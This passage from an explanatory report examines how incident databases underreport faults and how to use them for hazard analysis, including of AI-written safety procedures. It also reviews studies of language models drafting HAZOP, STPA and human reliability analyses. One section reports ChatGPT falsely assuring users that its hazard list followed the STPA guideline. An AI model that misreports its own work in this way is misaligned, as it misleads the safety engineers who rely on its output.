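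These arrangements encourage people to report, but they also make the counts unsuitable for measuring how often something happens. Because of the immunity, someone who may have broken a rule has much more reason to file a report than someone who noticed a confusing page and worked around it. A mechanic describing their own error may also be more inclined to mention the manual than an outside investigator would be, which could have raised the 58% further. A reference article also titled *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says people have often wrongly treated the data as statistically valid, and advises caution about claims based only on the number of reports.

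The counts do set a minimum for how often an error occurred. If the database has 40 accurate reports of separate cases in which a manual gave the wrong torque value, the error happened at least 40 times. The true number could be 50 or 5,000. A rise from 40 to 80 could mean that manuals got worse or that mechanics reported a larger share of the errors, and it's impossible to tell which from the database alone.

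### Checking hospital reports against patient charts

To find out how much incident reports miss, researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Hospitals have one, because staff write down test results, drugs and symptoms for every patient whether or not anything goes wrong.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, used these charts in a national study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It builds on a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of trouble, and doctors then reviewed 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, with or without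 an error. The inspector general's staff described each event to the hospital where it happened, asked whether any incident reporting system had captured it, and got answers for 293.

All 189 hospitals that replied had a system for reporting harm, but they had captured only 40 of the harmful events studied, or 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Reporting was no better for the most serious events, as staff had reported only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. Some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports in the two years between the events and the request for reports, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

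Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found that reporting systems caught an even lower share of harmful events, 1%, at three large hospitals known for their safety programmes. They reviewed 795 patient records from October 2004 using the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers check each chart for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal lab result, and investigate any they find. A doctor then confirms the result. The study's three methods found 393 harmful events in total. The trigger tool found 354, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four.

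The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger tool and partly funded this study, and every member of the team had some affiliation with it. That is a reason for caution about the 354 events the tool found, but it is unlikely to have reduced the number of voluntary reports to four. The inspector general's nurses used a modified version of the same tool, but found that 14% of events had been reported. Part of the difference may be that they gave hospitals a specific patient and event to look for, and accepted entries in specialised systems such as infection logs.

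Hospitals seem to have become better at capturing harm events since then. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeats the earlier study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events they answered questions about, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals were confirmed to have captured, compared with 14% in the earlier study.

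Hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients, so not all of the improvement came from staff reporting more. Hospitals also investigated a smaller share of what they captured. In the first study they investigated 28 of the 40 captured events, or about 10% of all the harm. In the second they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information. If those 48 are typical of all 94 captured events, hospitals investigated about 12% of all the harm, close to the share ten years earlier.

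### Where incidents drop out

An incident appears in a count of causes only if someone notices it, someone reports it, and an investigator looks into it and records the cause in a form that others can search.

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators thought staff had probably not recognised 62% of all the events as something to report. The most common reasons were that there was no visible error, that the harm was an expected side effect, and that it was minor or staff had dealt with it. Some symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. Staff had reported one of 17 harmful events involving catheters, which are so common that they may have come to seem normal.

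Staff do not always report what they notice. Another 25% of the events were of a kind that staff usually reported but this time had not. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that the law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they had reported only five of those.

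Fear could be a bigger obstacle to reporting in industry. For *Investigating written procedures in process safety*, Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues (2017) interviewed 72 workers at nine high-risk sites, including refineries, chemical plants and drilling operations. Most said they used procedures out of concern for their jobs or fear of punishment. Workers also described many outdated procedures and a disconnect between the people who write them and the people who use them. A worker who departs from a bad procedure to get the job done takes a risk by reporting its flaws, because doing so means admitting the departure.

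Investigations then lose more detail. For *Best Practices for Performing Investigations/Causal Analyses*, Kirsch, Dell and colleagues (2021) surveyed contractors at US Department of Energy sites. Some said that managers were reluctant to release workers to reconstruct an event, that self-imposed deadlines left less time for interviews and site visits, and that too much attention went to formatting the report. Kirsch and colleagues recommend short explanations and cause codes for less significant events. That is a sensible use of time, but studying minor events might also help a company find a faulty procedure before it hurts someone.

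The final record may still not contain the cause. In the 2012 study, hospitals could supply complete report forms for only 19 of the 40 events they had captured. All 19 forms gave the date, place and type of event, but only ten included any information on contributing factors. For the other 21 events, hospitals had often kept only basic details such as the type and date. In Europe, the aviation safety regulator's 2016 annual report linked 1,318 incidents to maintenance. But Hieminga and Turkoglu found that incident reports from across the EU seem difficult to categorise because of how the reporting tool's list of event types is built and used.

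### How uneven reporting changes the proportions

A record that misses 95% of incidents can still show the right proportions, as long as it misses 95% of every type. The trouble starts when some types are easier to report than others. Write *p*ᵢ for the share of all incidents that involve fault *i*, and *r*ᵢ for the chance that such an incident gets through all four stages. Then

recorded share of fault *i* = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

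where the bottom line adds up *p* × *r* for every type of fault. If all the *r* values are the same, they cancel out and the recorded share equals the true share.

Suppose a group of companies has 100 incidents in which a procedure left out a step and 100 in which it gave a wrong value. People notice the fault in all of the wrong-value cases but in only 20 of the omissions. They report half of what they notice, and investigators find and correctly code the cause in half of those reports. The record will then contain 25 wrong values and five omissions. The reporting rates are 25% and 5%, and the shares are

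0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 83%

for wrong values and 17% for omissions. An analyst who takes the record at face value would conclude that wrong values are five times as common, when the two are equally common.

An analyst with good estimates of the reporting rates could correct for underreporting by dividing each count by its rate. When the rate is low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. Five recorded omissions would mean 100 actual omissions at a reporting rate of 5%, but 250 at 2%.

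The table shows how large the effect can be in hospital data. It compares each event type's share of the 293 harmful events in the 2012 study with its share of the 40 that hospitals captured. The first four rows cover all the events, and the last two are narrower types within patient care.

| Type of event | Share of all harm | Share of captured events |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 38% | 35% |
| Patient care | 32% | 38% |
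| Surgery and other procedures | 21% | 18% |
| Infection | 9% | 10% |
| Falls with injury | 2% | 13% |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 8% | 0% |

The 40 captured events show the four broad groups in nearly the right proportions, but they badly misrepresent the narrower types. Staff reported all five falls and none of the 24 fluid overloads, so someone who saw only the captured events would conclude that falls were a significant problem and fluid overload didn't exist. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a fall happens at one moment in front of people trained to report it, while fluid builds up over hours. Administrators worried that such differences could draw money towards events that are easy to see, like falls, and away from slower ones like blood clots.

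Dividing by the reporting rate can't show how many fluid overloads occurred either, because zero reports divided by any rate is still zero. A rate from one setting also may not apply in another. Falls were the only type of event that hospital staff always reported in the 2012 sample, but a September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay.

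### Estimating what nobody reported

If two sources look for the same events independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first source finds *n*₁ events, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* events are in both, the estimated total is

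*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a company's incident reports reveal 40 faulty procedures, and auditors who read a random sample of procedures find 60 faulty ones, including 12 of the 40 (30%). If the auditors also found 30% of all the faulty procedures, there are 200 in total. The reports and the audit together found 88, so about 112 would still be undiscovered.

This works only if a fault included in one source is no more or less likely than other faults to be in the other. That assumption often fails, since a fault obvious to a mechanic is usually obvious to an auditor too. Imagine 100 obvious faults, of which each source includes 60%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each includes 5%. Each source will include about 65 faults, with about 36 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 117. The true total is 200, and nearly all of the missing faults are subtle. Estimating each type separately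 would help, but with only five subtle faults in each source, there would probably be no overlap to use in the formula.

The estimate can instead be too high if auditors skip procedures that have already caused an incident because they assume someone is fixing them. The overlap will then be too small. The analyst also has to tell when two entries describe the same fault, which is difficult if one is only five sentences long and doesn't name the procedure.

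The hospital studies don't provide the data the formula needs. The counts for the three methods that Classen and colleagues used add up to exactly their total of 393 events, so they show no overlap, perhaps because the team credited each event to a single method. The inspector general's staff asked hospitals only about events they had already found in the charts, so they don't know how many reported events the charts had missed. Both studies therefore treat chart review as close to the truth, although Classen and colleagues point out that charts don't record everything and that their total is probably a minimum.

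### AI-written documents in a biased record

Incident forms generally have no field for authorship, so an incident caused by an AI draft looks the same in the database as one caused by a human draft. The worker who files the report may not know how the company produced the document, and the investigator has little reason to ask. In the formula, *r* for "AI-written" is therefore close to zero, as it was for fluid overload. A search that found no incidents involving AI-written procedures would be weak evidence that there had been none.

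Omissions are likely to have a low reporting rate whoever writes the text. Anyone can check a wrong pressure limit against the gauge, but a missing step leaves nothing to check. An experienced mechanic may, out of habit, bleed the air without realising that the procedure doesn't mention it. A new one may follow the text exactly and, if nothing goes wrong, think the job went well. Neither mechanic sees anything to report, much like the hospital staff who didn't report harm because they saw no error.

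AI could make missing steps even harder for reviewers to notice, because a polished draft shows fewer signs of haste. A company that switches to AI could then receive fewer reports of missing steps even if the number of missing steps stays the same or rises.

When someone does get hurt, the record is likely to list the worker as at fault. Drury and colleagues mention an analysis of offshore accidents in which 31% involved maintenance procedures, and more than half of those were recorded as failures to follow the procedures. Such figures don't show how many of the procedures workers could have followed. Werfelman's *Failure to Follow* describes a later FAA report that found departures from procedure were typically due to organisational factors rather than an individual mechanic's actions. Yet Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance*, call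 failure to follow procedures one of the most pervasive problems in the field despite continued training. More training is unlikely to help much where the document is the problem.

Language models tend to include general safety sentences in their drafts, such as "ensure all hazardous energy is controlled before starting work". Suppose a draft has that sentence but no step for making an air cylinder safe, and the cylinder crushes a mechanic's hand. An investigator could say that the mechanic broke the general rule, and code the incident as a failure to follow the procedure. The omission would then be counted as a worker error instead of a document fault. Human writers use such sentences too, so some of the old records probably contain the same mistake.

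### What a biased record can still prove

Incomplete records can still help, because a hazard analysis doesn't always need frequencies. A single accurate report shows that a failure is possible, however many others went unreported. The debarker death, for example, shows that a written lockout procedure can leave out stored air and that the air can kill someone. One case may be enough for a HAZOP team deciding whether a deviation is credible, or for an FMEA team listing the ways a step can fail.

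This is a good reply, and it covers much of what people would want from old records. Drury and colleagues used their own data in roughly this way. They declined to say how large a part documents play, but they combined the reports with the literature to list good practices and the reasons companies don't follow them. One good practice is to watch someone use a new procedure before relying on it. Companies skip this because of time and cost, or because nobody is due to do the job while the procedure is being written. None of this depends on whether the true share of document problems is 6% or 58%, and it applies just as well to a procedure drafted by a model.

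The reply has two limits. First, a case involving a human-written procedure proves that the fault is possible and dangerous, but not that a language model will make it. Someone has to find the fault in an actual AI draft, which is fairly easy to test. Second, the absence of a recorded case doesn't show that a failure can't happen. An FMEA team that removes a failure from its list because the database has no example of it makes the same mistake as a hospital that concludes it has no fluid overloads because none were reported.

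## Pantex and NASA: using old incident reports to analyse new work

A single report can show a hazard team that a failure is possible, but only if someone on the team knows about the report. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart American nuclear weapons, hazard teams mostly relied on what their members happened to remember. *Human Error Mitigation Initiative (HEMI)* (Brannon, Wenner and colleagues, 2004) proposed starting from the incident records instead. NASA researchers later tried something similar with thousands of aviation and rail reports, and also asked whether lessons from one industry apply in another. Their answer suggests which lessons might still apply when a language model writes a safety document instead of a person.

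### Why the Pantex analyses depended on who took part

Pantex's hazard teams already had help from specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and instructions, yet errors continued. The teams' main method was a walkdown, a demonstration of the task for observers. The observers noticed different things depending on their backgrounds. A specialist in body mechanics might notice a load above shoulder height, while one who had worked in training might notice a task that is easy to forget.

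Some walkdowns had no human factors specialist. Others were so crowded that people couldn't see the tool or hear the explanation, and asked questions that somebody had already answered. At most one production technician took part, and social pressure could stop that person from speaking candidly. One analyst's memory of a single incident could lead to a design change, while forgotten problems got no attention. Teams working on different weapons could also miss each other's findings.

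HAZOP is more structured but has a similar problem. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) point out that different teams can get different results for nominally identical processes. They still defend HAZOP because it imposes discipline on a team and documents its judgements.

For safety documents, the most serious weakness at Pantex was that the walkdowns generally assumed the procedure was correct and clear. They looked for hazards that would be present if technicians did the task exactly as written. That can reveal a dangerous step, but it makes a missing or ambiguous one easy to overlook.

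### What the Pantex reports showed

Brannon and colleagues of Sandia National Laboratories looked for evidence in four sets of records that many employees didn't know existed. Significant Finding Investigations covered mechanical and electrical problems in weapons and didn't mention people. Test System Investigations, which dealt with problems attributed to test equipment, were mostly in paper folders that someone would have to read one by one. Unsatisfactory Reports, which came from the military, were more useful. A search for maintenance and handling problems found more than 300 reports, and about 60% of the human and handling incidents reviewed were related to procedures. But some reports had blank descriptions.

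Most of the evidence came from ORPS, the Department of Energy's incident database. Its cause codes were unreliable because one investigator might record an administrative error where another would record a technician's error, so Brannon and colleagues read the reports instead. After more than a hundred, they concluded that most of the incidents were related to procedures, and they sorted the procedure-related reports from 1991 to 2003 into six categories.

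| Category | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure undefined, incomplete or easy to misread | 289 | 55% |
| Procedure not enforced | 79 | 15% |
| No procedure or policy | 77 | 15% |
| Too little training | 58 | 11% |
| Wrong or conflicting references to other documents | 12 | 2% |
| Procedures too specific to one area or weapon | 11 | 2% |

At least one report appears in two categories, so the 526 entries represent fewer than 526 separate incidents. The percentages leave out incidents unrelated to procedures, so the 55% for unclear or incomplete text is not a share of all Pantex incidents. Brannon and colleagues say that the categories overlap and that someone else could interpret the causes differently.

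The largest category is also too broad to be much use in analysing AI drafts, because it includes both instructions that workers misread and instructions with parts missing. A switch to AI might make misreadings rarer without reducing omissions. The Department's current codes separate the two problems, as A5B2C05 and A5B2C08, but an analyst would have to reread the 289 entries to sort them this way.

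The reports also tended to blame someone. A third party usually wrote them, and the information in them rarely supported any correction beyond training or a reprimand. Brannon and colleagues suggested adding a section where the people involved could give their own account.

The researchers also tried to save time with Knowledgist, a program that searches text for combinations of subject, action and object. It couldn't connect to ORPS directly, so they downloaded search results by hand and loaded them into the program. This was still less effective than reading the reports.

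### Where Sandia wanted to direct effort

The abstract in the official record for Sandia National Laboratories' *Human error mitigation initiative (HEMI)* says that operating procedures "undergo notably less development rigor" than tooling and process flow. The recommendation to put more of the effort into procedures follows from this. But the incident counts can't establish the difference in rigour, because they don't measure how much work went into each of the three.

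Brannon and colleagues wanted analysts to know about recurring problems before a walkdown began. They planned a tool combining checklists with ways of studying how people actually do a task, including interviews with experienced workers. Analysts would then add what they learned to the records. The team also planned new incident forms and a Technician Error Reporting System, which would collect near misses and errors, keep reporters anonymous and protect them from repercussions. They cited NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as an example of how this could work.

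All of this was still a plan in 2004. The study showed that a plant's own archive could point analysts towards a problem their method tended to miss, but it didn't test whether they would then find more hazards or whether technicians would make fewer errors.

### How NASA's method works

Pantex had years of reports about the same kind of work, but designers of a new aircraft system may have none, for example when one person will supervise several drones. *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports* (Irshad and Walsh, 2024) describes a method developed at NASA to help with hazard analysis at this early stage.

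They wanted error-producing conditions and error mechanisms as well as a list of errors. An error-producing condition is something that makes an error more likely, such as fatigue or a badly designed signal. An error mechanism is the path from those conditions to the error. In one rail example, a poor shift pattern leads to fatigue, which combines with a poor workspace, weak regulations or a poor safety culture, and the driver brakes late or not at all.

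Irshad and Walsh first downloaded American aviation reports on accidents since 2020, and rail reports from the United States and Europe. They then kept only the entries that described a cause in English.

The next step is topic modelling, which groups texts on similar subjects. A program called BERTopic converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups descriptions with similar numbers, and lists ten typical words or phrases for each group. One aviation group had phrases like "failure maintain proper" and "glide path", which an expert interpreted as pilots failing to keep to the correct path on approach. Another consisted of phrases like "wet grass" and "turf runway", and the expert discarded it as too poor to use. The expert also removed groups about bird strikes, mechanical failures and other causes outside the study, and merged groups that described the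 same problem.

The researchers used the remaining themes to search the reports. For each theme, they wrote one to three questions, such as "What leads to drivers not respecting warnings?" A second program, sentence-BERT, converts each question into numbers too and ranks the reports by how close they are to it in meaning, so it can find relevant reports that use different words. Experts read the top five results, turned to the full investigation report if an entry was too short, and wrote down the errors, conditions and mechanisms.

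| Stage | Aviation | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports downloaded | 6,501 | 3,867 |
| Entries with usable text | 3,826 | 2,979 |
| Topics from the software | 260 | 208 |
| Topics about relevant human errors | 83 | 42 |
| Themes after merging | 25 | 20 |
| Final human errors | 14 | 9 |

Both programs use BERT, an early kind of language model that learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on either side. Here it sorts and finds reports but writes nothing, so an expert can trace a result back to a real accident. Newer systems also generate text. Riley, Smithson Whitehead and Wylie (2025), in *Towards predictive accident prevention*, retrieve past maritime incidents similar to a new one, then put them and their lessons into a prompt for a generative model. That could save experts more time, but it brings back the risk of fabrication.

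The method can miss rare problems, because Irshad and Walsh set the software to ignore any topic found in fewer than three reports. A fault like the missing bleeding step in the debarker procedure might never become a theme. Later on, though, they kept every condition they found, even if only one report mentioned it.

Some of the conditions also came from the experts, not the reports. The aviation entries often didn't explain why a pilot made an error, so the researchers recorded stress if the pilot had faced a sudden emergency and high workload if the accident happened during landing. These are reasonable guesses, but a designer who treats them as findings from 3,826 entries would give them too much weight.

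### Testing lessons from another industry

Irshad and Walsh found three errors in both industries: failing to comply with an operating procedure, failing to maintain speed, and "misrepresenting a signal". Only the last had a condition recorded in both, inattention. Even so, they judged that every condition recorded for these errors in one industry could also apply in the other. For example, habitual driving appeared only in the rail reports, but pilots can also act out of habit.

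Irshad and Walsh judged that four of the six errors found only in rail could apply to aviation, including poor route planning, and that three of the 11 found only in aviation could apply to rail, including failure to communicate. They conclude that most of their findings can inform safety in the other industry, as long as they aren't industry-specific, like forgetting to extend the landing gear. If industry-specific errors are included in the count, ten of the 20 different errors, or half, could transfer.

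The researchers based these numbers on their own engineering judgement, not on a comparison with later accidents. For instance, they judged the rail error "poor signalling" relevant to aviation by interpreting it as air traffic control giving poor information. With enough reinterpretation, almost any error could apply almost anywhere, so a stricter test would be to have people who hadn't seen the results make the same decisions.

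A version of the study appeared in a journal of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in January 2026, and Irshad later discussed it in an ASME interview, *Lessons from the Past*. Irshad thinks the existence of shared errors matters more than their exact number, and explains that lessons can transfer because different tasks may make similar mental demands. The researchers have since used their findings to analyse hazards for a remotely operated drone in hurricane relief. They are also exploring a chat assistant for HADES, a new hazard analysis tool, but Irshad says the method should help experts, not replace them.

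Morais (2021) also builds on the idea that industries can learn from each other. *Identification of human errors and influencing factors* uses a dataset of accidents from different sectors, organised around human errors and the factors that influence them. The dataset needs constant additions, partly because new technology and new ways of organising work change how people behave.

### The condition for transfer

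The NASA work suggests that a lesson applies to a new setting if errors arise by the same mechanism, even if the tasks differ. A train driver and a pilot do different jobs, but either can misread a signal because they aren't paying attention. A lesson from one task may, however, fail in another that looks identical if the errors arise in different ways.

Replacing a human writer with a language model is a case of this second kind. The task is still to write a lockout procedure, and the result may look the same. To see which lessons carry over, it helps to split the mechanism into how the fault gets into the text and how the text then puts someone in danger.

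A technician who reads "close the main valve" in front of three valves has the same problem whether a person or an AI wrote the instruction. Brannon and colleagues cite research by Marcus, Cooper and Sweller which suggests that instructions become hard to understand when they overload working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A complex task or a confusing presentation can cause this, whoever wrote the instructions.

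An experiment on aircraft inspection cards, also cited by Brannon and colleagues, supports this. Patel and colleagues compared the original paper cards with improved paper cards and a computer version. Both new versions were easier to understand and use than the original, which suggests that the gains came from better content and layout rather than from the computer. Pantex was about to put its procedures on screens without a concerted effort to rewrite them first, and Brannon and colleagues worried that the procedures would keep their old faults.

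A language model is likely to leave out different steps than a human writer. An experienced mechanic probably omits mostly familiar steps, which can seem too obvious to write down, while a model probably omits mostly what is unusual about the machine. A reviewer who learned from old records to look for missing routine steps could therefore look in the wrong part of an AI draft.

The same division helps in choosing remedies. Putting one action in each step, naming each valve and watching a technician try the procedure all address the reader's difficulties, so they should help whether a person or a model wrote the draft. Other remedies help the writer, such as training or more time. For a model, the nearest equivalents are supplying the machine's manual and a description of the machine from someone who has inspected it.

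### The objection that new systems fail in new ways

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Nancy Leveson, one of STPA's developers, is sceptical about using the past to predict the future. Leveson argues that "historical data tells us only about the past", while people usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough. Even if the design stays the same, people start using it differently or the conditions around it change. Leveson is mainly criticising estimates of likelihood, but the argument also applies to any hazard list that comes only from old accidents.

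Software makes this worse. Engineers have seen how worn valves fail, but software can do exactly what its developers intended and still cause an accident because they misunderstood what the system needed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that traditional methods rest on outdated assumptions about what causes accidents, and expects AI in process control to add to the difficulty. According to the *STPA Handbook*, STPA can identify early in development some of the "unknown unknowns" that people previously found only in operation.

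The NASA method can find only themes that are already in the reports, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict AI faults from human ones. Suppose a vendor updates a model, and a company's next 200 procedures all lack a step that the previous model included. No archive of human-written procedures contains that event, so the NASA method wouldn't find it. An STPA team might, because it would ask what happens if an approved instruction changes without the reviewer knowing.

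But the objection applies much more to causes than to consequences, so an STPA team can still use the old records to decide which losses to start from and to identify which missing steps are likely to be deadly.

Leveson's own account of causes also allows for learning from past accidents. She divides causes into the events of the accident, the conditions that led to those events, and the wider failures of control that allowed the conditions to arise. The events are usually unique to one accident, but failures of control, such as poor management of change, can contribute to many. Leveson (2010) complains in *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* that major accidents with similar underlying causes keep happening because people too often fail to learn from earlier ones.

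The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, supports both sides. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and heating it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed couldn't react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions, and safety experts had never reviewed them. The instructions didn't cover nitrogen flow because people thought it wasn't critical.

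Relying on the old tests was the mistake Leveson warns about. But the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Leveson asks whether Shell had recorded those incidents in its safety information system, and whether the people at Moerdijk had checked it. If Shell had recorded them, a search could have warned the people at Moerdijk.

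The case also shows that human and AI writers sometimes omit things for the same reason. A language model working from the plant's documents would probably have left out the nitrogen too, because the people who wrote those documents didn't know it mattered. When the organisation lacks the knowledge, lessons about why human writers leave things out may also apply to AI.

### Using old incidents to check a new analysis

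Incident archives can also show that a hazard analysis is incomplete. Leveson criticises the official risk assessment for the Black Hawk helicopter on this basis. The assessment rated a loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, although lost communication between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and fighter pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. The official assessment omitted that set of conditions, which the STPA analysis included.

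Leveson also describes a more careful check, by Jamal and colleagues, at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had analysed part of the plant before it started operating and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later showed that the team had missed a requirement to cut off a gas supply when another unit tripped. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same design, using only information from before the plant started. It identified the cause with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This is one system and one incident, and Leveson has an obvious interest in STPA doing well, but the test is well designed because it checks both analyses against a fire that neither team knew about.

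A company could do the same with its analysis of AI-written procedures by holding back some past incidents and then checking whether the analysis covers them. How much it learns depends on how many it holds back. If an analysis covers a share *c* of the failures that matter, and the company draws *n* incidents at random from those failures, the chance that the analysis covers them all is

*cⁿ*

An analysis that covers 80% of the failures has an 80% chance of passing a test against one incident, a 33% chance against five and about a 1% chance against 20. Passing against one incident is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is complete, although a single miss proves a gap. Even 20 successes would not show whether it covers failures that are missing from the records because of reporting bias or because only AI drafting produces them.

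US law already requires a limited version of this for some chemical plants. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires hazard analyses to address previous incidents that could have been catastrophic. This is useful because it makes a team consider hazards it already knows about, but it doesn't test whether the team would have found them without being told.

A blind test is harder to arrange if the team uses AI. The analysts can avoid reading the NIOSH report on the debarker, but the report is public, so a language model may have been trained on it. A company would get a fairer result if it used its own unpublished incident reports and kept them out of the files the model can search.

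## Tests of hazard analyses written by language models

A blind test against real accidents needs good records and a team that hasn't seen them. Most researchers who test AI-written hazard analyses use a quicker method. They give a model a description of a system, ask for the analysis and have experts mark it. This gives direct evidence of faults in AI drafts. The main weakness is that most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have released much better ones since.

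### Early tests of ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, to help with an STPA of a water heater. The hazard was water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They asked 78 questions about three versions of the heater, such as whether switching it on too early could cause the hazard, and classified every word of the answers. Of the answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. As the heater gained valves and a second control loop, the share of words classified as incorrect rose from about 11% to 36%. One answer included the false claim that the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, when incoming water can cool it.

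*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) reports that ChatGPT mistakenly listed the failure of a satellite's onboard processor as a hazard. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a satellite coming too close to another one, so a processor failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The answer also included an assurance that its hazards followed the STPA guideline, but such an assurance is no evidence that they did, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of the text.

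Charalampidou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in 2024. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that about half of the unsafe control actions the model generated needed expert correction. That figure is now out of date, but models made the same kinds of error in later tests.

### HAZOP worksheets that resemble expert work

A HAZOP worksheet lists deviations such as "no flow" with their causes, consequences and safeguards. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave one piping and instrumentation diagram and one standard prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. Each model produced whole worksheets, dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. The study came out in February 2026, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

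All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet. The measure was an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how much of the generated text matches the reference) with recall *R* (how much of the reference the generated text covers):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were "semantically valid". Lee and colleagues measured this separately from similarity, so a valid scenario is presumably one whose causes and consequences make sense for the plant in the diagram. For example, the invented scenario "The outlet valve fails closed, so flow stops and the pump overheats" describes a real danger. Changing "closed" to "open" makes it nonsense, even though 11 of the 12 words still match.

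Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, 7 to 13 of them would be valid, and a HAZOP team would have to reject the other 20 or more. A worksheet from Llama cost about one cent, so nearly all the cost of using these drafts would be paying experts to review them. The validity rate doesn't measure how many hazards the worksheets left out.

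The 765 multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* have a similar limitation, since picking a hazard from a list is easier than noticing that one is missing. The benchmark also includes 404 realistic lab scenarios. The paper concludes that the models it tested were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

The HAZOP worksheets relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as operator checks and training, rather than on equipment such as relief valves or automatic shutdowns, which can still work if someone forgets a step. This is a particular problem for a company that also uses AI to write its procedures, because its hazard analysis would then rely on procedures that may have omissions of their own.

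Better prompts might help. For *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) split the analysis of a portable water production system into several prompts, supplied worked examples and asked the model to reason in steps. System experts reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers see a possible role for AI in early hazard identification, but still advise caution. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025), from the same symposium, compared AI-written hazard analyses and safety goals with experienced engineers' work, and concluded that models could improve documentation and traceability but not replace the engineers. Because these tests used different systems and reviewers, it isn't clear how much careful prompting would raise the 19–37% range.

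### Methods followed only in part

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) without an analyst's help. FRAM maps the activities in a piece of work to find how ordinary variation in several of them could combine to cause harm. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and closer to the requested format. But both models failed to use systems thinking, the attention to interactions on which both methods depend, and failed to follow up on their own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because the unsafe commands identified in one step have to come from the control diagram drawn in the step before.

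An earlier study, *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* by Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, was more favourable. They worked through healthcare and aviation examples by questioning ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) interactively, and saw opportunities for safety analysts. The difference may come from this interactive approach, since an analyst who asks follow-up questions has a chance to notice when an answer ignores the previous one.

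Hildebrandt and Arigi, at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, tested Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make mistakes in a given situation (*From Checklists to Chatbots*, 2025). Claude first wrote two versions of an emergency in which a broken steam generator tube at a nuclear plant leaks reactor coolant into the steam system. One version was simple, and the other included equipment failures and fewer staff. Claude then analysed both with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two experts in the method reviewed the result.

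Hildebrandt and Arigi judged the emergencies technically coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings. The analysis was much weaker. It listed six possible human failures without the operational narrative, timeline and task analysis that should come first. It treated failure to cool the reactor and failure to lower its pressure as separate, although analysts commonly combine them because cooling and pressure affect each other. It named "dominant failure modes" without calculating any probabilities. It also used the category "teamwork" in place of the method's "interteam coordination", which one expert noted this emergency wouldn't normally need. Hildebrandt and Arigi think the model mixed up several methods from its training data.

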